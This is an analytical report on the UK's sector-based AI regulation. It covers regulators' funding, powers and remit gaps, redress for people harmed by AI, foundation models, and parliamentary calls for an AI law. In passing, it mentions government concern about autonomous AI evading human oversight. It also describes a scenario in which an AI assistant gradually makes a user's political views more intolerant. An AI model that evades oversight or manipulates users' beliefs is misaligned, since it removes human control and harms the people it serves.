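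In September 2025 ministers announced £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* gives three examples. Ofgem, the energy regulator, would develop an AI tool to speed up approvals for clean energy infrastructure. The Civil Aviation Authority would use AI to analyse air accident reports and to accelerate the adoption of drones. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would help the nuclear industry use AI to manage dangerous waste. Only the ONR's project is clearly about overseeing other organisations' AI, and its grant of £261,028 is about a tenth of the total. The government did not say how much the other two regulators would receive.

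The Regulatory Innovation Office similarly described the AI Capability Fund as a way to help regulators adopt tools such as AI to speed up approvals and reduce the compliance burden. The DRCF's digital library does not fit neatly into either category, since it should help firms find the rules but does not give regulators more staff who can examine AI systems.

Tools for a regulator's own work can still help with oversight. If software halves the time Ofgem spends on an application, it could move some staff to other tasks. Staff who have seen an AI tool make mistakes in their own office may also ask companies better questions. Both benefits depend on how managers use the time and experience, and a regulator that has promised ministers faster approvals will probably use the time for more approvals.

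In its bid, the ONR argued point by point that its project met an international definition of research and development, which suggests that the funding came from a research budget. The ONR wrote the bid in June 2025, hoped for approval by the end of July and planned to finish by March 2026. It listed the "compressed timescale" as a source of risk. Like the Pioneer Fund's grants, an award of this kind suits a study or a prototype better than a permanent team.

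In the same announcement, ministers promised £11 million for new AI assurance tools, about four times what they offered regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute had supported the AI assurance market but warned against relying on it too heavily. Private assurers can check many more systems than regulators can, but a company can ignore an assurer's advice, and someone has to be able to judge the assurer's work.

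### The action plans of 2026

On 28 January 2026 the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote to 19 regulators. She asked each to publish a plan by May for enabling "safe AI-powered innovation" and to report every year on how its approach had supported innovation and growth, according to Parallel Parliament. The emphasis had changed since 2024, when ministers wanted to know about risks and skills. The letter suggested four steps, none of which concerned staff, budgets or enforcement: publish guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, make approval processes compatible with AI products, consider releasing data, and create sandboxes where they would help.

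The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), replied with its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026). In it, ORR says that its role is "not to regulate AI itself" but to make sure that rail companies' use of AI meets their existing obligations, which is almost exactly the white paper's approach. The plan has six actions, all due by March 2027.

Two of the actions would directly help ORR to oversee AI on the railway. It committed to publish a strategy on the safety risks of digital systems by September 2026, and to update its guidance on how rail safety law applies to AI by December. The guidance update responds to a real problem, since an official review had found that few people in the industry knew about the existing standards and guidance. In a third action, ORR would use AI in its own work to look for patterns in passengers' complaints and in the help that disabled passengers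 receive.

A fourth action combines the two. New trains and track need ORR's authorisation before they enter service, and the regulator planned to study how AI is used in that process. It would look at whether AI could help its staff assess applications, and at how to treat evidence of compliance that applicants have produced with AI. The second task is much harder, because an assessor has to tell whether an AI-generated test result is reliable or only looks reliable, which takes the technical expertise that DSIT found missing in 2023. The last two actions are to find out what prevents the release of rail data and to report on whether sandboxes would be useful.

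ORR has also trained its staff to use AI tools and built one that finds overlooked evidence in its internal documents. But the plan includes neither a budget nor the number of ORR staff who can examine a rail company's AI system. In May 2023, according to Parallel Parliament, an MP asked ministers how much each regulator spent on regulating AI and how many of its staff worked on it wholly or partly. Such figures are hard to produce under the UK model, because an inspector who checks a signalling system that contains AI is doing rail safety work and may never record any of it as AI. Even so, ORR could count the staff it has trained to assess such systems and publish the number in its promised annual progress reports.

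## Which uses of AI fell outside regulators' remits and powers

Money and expertise help a regulator only where the law lets it act. The Ada Lovelace Institute examined the white paper in 2023 and found that no regulator was clearly responsible for some uses of AI, and that some regulators could not properly inspect the AI systems in their own fields. It also found that people harmed by AI often had legal rights they could not realistically enforce.

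### Uses with no clear regulator

The UK has strong regulators for fields such as finance and medicines, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found only limited overlap between the fields the UK has traditionally regulated and those where AI carries significant risks. It identified gaps in recruitment and employment, education, policing, benefits administration, tax fraud detection, and unregulated businesses such as shops.

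The Equality Act and the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, still apply to nearly all of these uses, but they lack a regulator that knows the field and is responsible for putting the five principles into practice there.

Even in a closely regulated company such as a bank, whose lending the Financial Conduct Authority supervises, no regulator comprehensively monitors hiring. The white paper's example of Good AI Recruitment is an easier case than most because the company is an agency, so the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate has a role. If an employer used the same shortlisting software to hire its own staff, the Inspectorate would have no role, and oversight would fall to the ICO and the EHRC.

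Public bodies have extra duties under equality, human rights and administrative law, and some services have their own regulator, such as the Care Quality Commission for health and social care. Policing and education have an uneven network of regulators. Benefits and tax administration have no specific regulator, although government was already using AI there to look for fraud. The institute asked ministers to explain who would apply the principles in such areas. It suggested extending existing regulators' remits or creating a "backstop regulator" for areas that remained uncovered.

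Three years later, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found similar gaps. The committee of MPs and peers had heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that recognises faces in public places without consent. It called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated its regulation.

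### Regulators without the necessary powers

A regulator whose remit covers an AI system may still lack the power to examine it. A technical audit requires access to the system's code, data and infrastructure, which not every regulator can demand. Education regulators, for example, cannot compel the organisations they oversee to publish particular data or provide it to the people who use their services.

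Some regulators also warned the government that they might "lack the statutory basis to consider the application of the principles". Parliament creates most regulators for stated purposes, and they can't add to those purposes themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected that, without legislation, some regulators would have to give the principles a low priority or ignore them where they seemed to conflict with a statutory duty.

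It recommended considering a common set of AI powers for all regulators. These would include stronger powers to request information from companies that develop or use AI, and powers over developers before a product reaches the market. A common set would prevent a company from facing serious scrutiny in one sector and almost none in another. But some regulators would gain intrusive powers they seldom need and lack the staff to use well, so a careful survey of which regulators lack which powers should come first.

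In its February 2024 response to the consultation, DSIT said it would review regulators' powers and remits for gaps, but it does not appear to have published the results. Without them, Parliament cannot easily tell whether a regulator that has done little about AI lacks powers, money or interest.

### Rights that are hard to use

The institute commissioned the law firm AWO to test the government's plans against three imagined cases in which AI causes unintended harm. In the first, an employer uses AI to manage shifts. In the second, a lender uses it to analyse biometric data, such as a face or voice, in a mortgage application. In the third, the Department for Work and Pensions uses a chatbot built on a foundation model to advise people claiming benefits. AWO asked the same five questions about each case.

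| Question | Shift management | Mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law impose requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator prevent the harm by enforcing them? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
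| Can people realistically use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

Suppose an employer's shift software starts giving a warehouse worker fewer and more erratic hours. AWO found that the UK GDPR and the Equality Act impose some requirements on the employer before it introduces the software, but do not address all the harms in this case or fundamentally prevent the employer from using it.

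The next protection is the regulators responsible, the ICO and the EHRC. They have limited information about individual workplaces, limited powers and few staff for the number of employers they cover, so the worker probably has to discover the problem alone. The itemised pay statement required by employment law would show that earnings had dropped, but not how the software chose the shifts.

If the worker does find out, they can claim for breaches of data protection, for discrimination and, if they are an employee, for some harms connected with being dismissed. They cannot claim for a general decline in working conditions, so a worker whose hours have merely become unpredictable could get through every earlier stage and have no case to bring. Data protection claims go to a civil court. An employment tribunal can hear the others, but only from people with the right employment status or a protected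 characteristic, such as race or sex, that is relevant to the claim.

The mortgage applicant is much better protected because the Financial Conduct Authority has strong powers and concentrates on one sector, and because the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints for free. Yet AWO rated the applicant's chance of discovering the harm as poor because the software's logic is so opaque. The complaints system is the best of the three, but it is of little use to applicants who don't know they have been harmed.

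AWO's ratings are lawyers' judgments about hypothetical cases, so they show where protection is weak but not how often people suffer as a result. AWO also assumed that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have relaxed the UK GDPR's restrictions on important decisions that software makes alone. That bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change, so the assumption has proved fairly accurate. AWO observed that the ICO and the EHRC had not always fully used their existing powers, a weakness that new legislation would not fix.

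The institute proposed piloting an "AI ombudsman" to help people use their rights. Anyone affected by AI as a worker, consumer or citizen would have a single place to complain. The ombudsman would help to resolve complaints or send them to the appropriate regulator, and would report to government on the harms people were experiencing. The institute pointed out that people harmed by AI were getting nothing equivalent to the pilot advice service that the Pioneer Fund paid for to help businesses with questions about AI.

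The pilot would have been cheap, and its records would have given the ICO and the EHRC some of the information they lacked. But the Financial Ombudsman Service works well partly because it can order firms to pay compensation. An AI ombudsman without that power could do little about an employer that refused to cooperate, and it would hear only from people who already suspected AI had harmed them.

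### Why foundation models do not fit

The white paper assumes that a regulator can address a harm by dealing with the business that uses the AI. This works reasonably well for software built for one purpose. But with a foundation model, one company trains the model, another may host it, a third builds a product on it, and a fourth uses the product on customers or staff. An error in the model can affect everything built on it.

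If Good AI Recruitment's software, a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-taking tool all ran on the same model and shared a flaw, three or more regulators would each see only the problem in their own field. Each could tell the organisation it regulates to stop using the product, but none would clearly be responsible for making the developer fix the model. The organisations may know too little about the model to fix the flaw themselves.

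Liability can also fall on the wrong companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that large developers might use contracts to pass legal and financial risk to smaller companies further down the supply chain. It thought this would be especially bad for the UK, whose AI industry is stronger in applying models than in building them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in 2026 that developers still had "far too much freedom" to pass on risk in this way.

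DSIT conceded in its white paper that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but called specific regulatory action premature because it might stifle innovation and discourage businesses from adopting AI. That was defensible in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when few officials could have written good rules for such systems. Instead, the government funded a taskforce, later the AI Security Institute, to study them. By February 2024, DSIT accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once the risks were better understood.

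Labour came to power that July with a manifesto commitment on the safety of the most advanced models, but a promised consultation on a bill was repeatedly delayed. One witness told the human rights committee in October 2025 that ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

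AWO did another legal analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute that year, this time on AI assistants that converse with people and carry out tasks for them. In one of its four scenarios, an assistant gradually reinforces a user's political views until they become more intolerant. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes significant legal gaps in all four. The study concluded that the law of England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms such assistants can cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). The political scenario shows the limits of sector regulation, because political persuasion by a chatbot doesn't belong to any sector. Such persuasion is a hard case for any legal system, though, and a law strict enough to prevent it might also restrict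 legitimate speech.

### The duty to have due regard

The white paper anticipated only one new law for its framework, a duty on regulators to have due regard to the five principles. Regulators would have had to consider the principles in their work, but could have decided that another aim mattered more or that a principle was irrelevant to the case.

The duty would have given a legal basis for considering the principles to regulators that doubted they had one. It would also have let someone challenge in court a regulator that had ignored the principles altogether. But it would not have extended any regulator's remit or given it power to inspect an AI system. It also would not have given the warehouse worker a claim against the employer, because it applied to regulators, not companies.

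Many respondents to the 2023 consultation supported the duty. The Ada Lovelace Institute did too, but worried that a regulator could satisfy it just by stating that it had considered the principles when setting its strategy. The Institute wanted regulators to report to Parliament on their progress against specified measures and to publish data that let outsiders judge whether the framework was reducing harm. Those additions would probably have achieved more than the duty, because they would have exposed regulators that did nothing.

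The government deferred a decision on whether to give regulators a statutory duty to have due regard to the White Paper's AI principles. In February 2024 DSIT argued that a non-statutory approach was easier to adapt while the framework was new. It said it would keep the duty under review, but Parliament never enacted it.

Some critics objected to the way ministers had pursued the model rather than to the model itself. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Internet Policy Review, 2023), Huw Roberts and colleagues argued that relying on existing regulators could produce rules well suited to each field. They objected to the government's growing emphasis on weakening checks to promote innovation, and warned that the UK might end up reluctantly following other jurisdictions, particularly the European Union. On this view, the data protection bill was a serious mistake,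 because a framework that gets all its legal force from existing statutes becomes weaker whenever Parliament weakens one of them.

### Parliament's case for a law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators who gave evidence in February 2026 asked for closer cooperation and more funding, and warned that statutory powers alone could not deal with AI's ethical harms.

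The committee went further in its September report, calling for an AI bill and a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and risk-based rules for others, with strong sanctions. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said a single AI regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions and due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that use their systems.

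The government had two months to reply. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group, which had given evidence to the inquiry, joined others in writing to the Prime Minister to complain.

In November a House of Commons committee approached the problem from the developers' end. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, most of which concern the companies that build the most advanced models:

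- No definition of acceptable harms or thresholds of risk.
- No legal power to obtain access to models.
- No independent verification of companies' safety claims.
- Too few controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models before release.
- No requirement to provide evidence of safety before release.
- No mandatory reporting of incidents.
- No power to restrict or halt the use of a model.
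- Too few safeguards for releases that a company cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
- Inadequate rules on liability and redress.
- Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The committee praised the AI Security Institute's research but stressed that it "is not a regulator". Developers give it access voluntarily, so it has no guarantee of seeing a new model before release, and companies do not have to act if they disagree with its view of a model's safety. The committee suggested, among other measures, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This would go much further than the duty proposed in 2023 because it would apply to the companies themselves.

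### The cyber clause and the ministers' defence

By then ministers had started to legislate for one part of the problem. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, announced that the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The risks included loss of control, where an autonomous AI system evades human oversight. The government also planned to look at how to identify and report near misses. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control.

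Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a week later the government tabled an amendment on AI, to be followed by detailed regulations and consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and sanction those that refuse. The developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could fall within the bill as a critical supplier.

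This departed from the white paper because it would apply directly to developers. It might cover most of the large ones, since energy companies and data centres are likely to use the leading models. But its purpose would be to protect essential services, so it would not help a rejected job candidate or a worker with erratic shifts find out what the software had done or get compensation.

Smith criticised the government for introducing such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for debate. She also argued that the UK depends on American and Chinese models and would suffer if it deterred their makers. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The difference suggests that the UK could lose access to some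 models or receive them later. However, the UK had no AI law, so AI legislation cannot be the only cause of such delays.

Ministers continued to defend regulation at the point of use for everything else. Their best argument, from the white paper, was that harm depends on the setting and existing regulators know their settings best. A new regulator would also take years to set up and would compete with existing ones for the few specialists. For the most advanced models, ministers wanted international agreement first. Most developers of these models are in the United States and China, and the UK would find it hard to enforce rules on them by itself.

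The committees' strongest reply is that expertise in a sector does not help when the fault lies in a model that no sector regulator can reach, or when nobody regulates the sector. Their members agreed that some of the work had to be international. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was collecting evidence on a global convention for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, but it also wanted domestic measures in the short and medium term. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in 2023 that international agreements on AI would work only if countries had robust rules at home to support them. For example, if the G20 agreed in 2027 that developers must report serious incidents, the UK would still need a law to make them do it.
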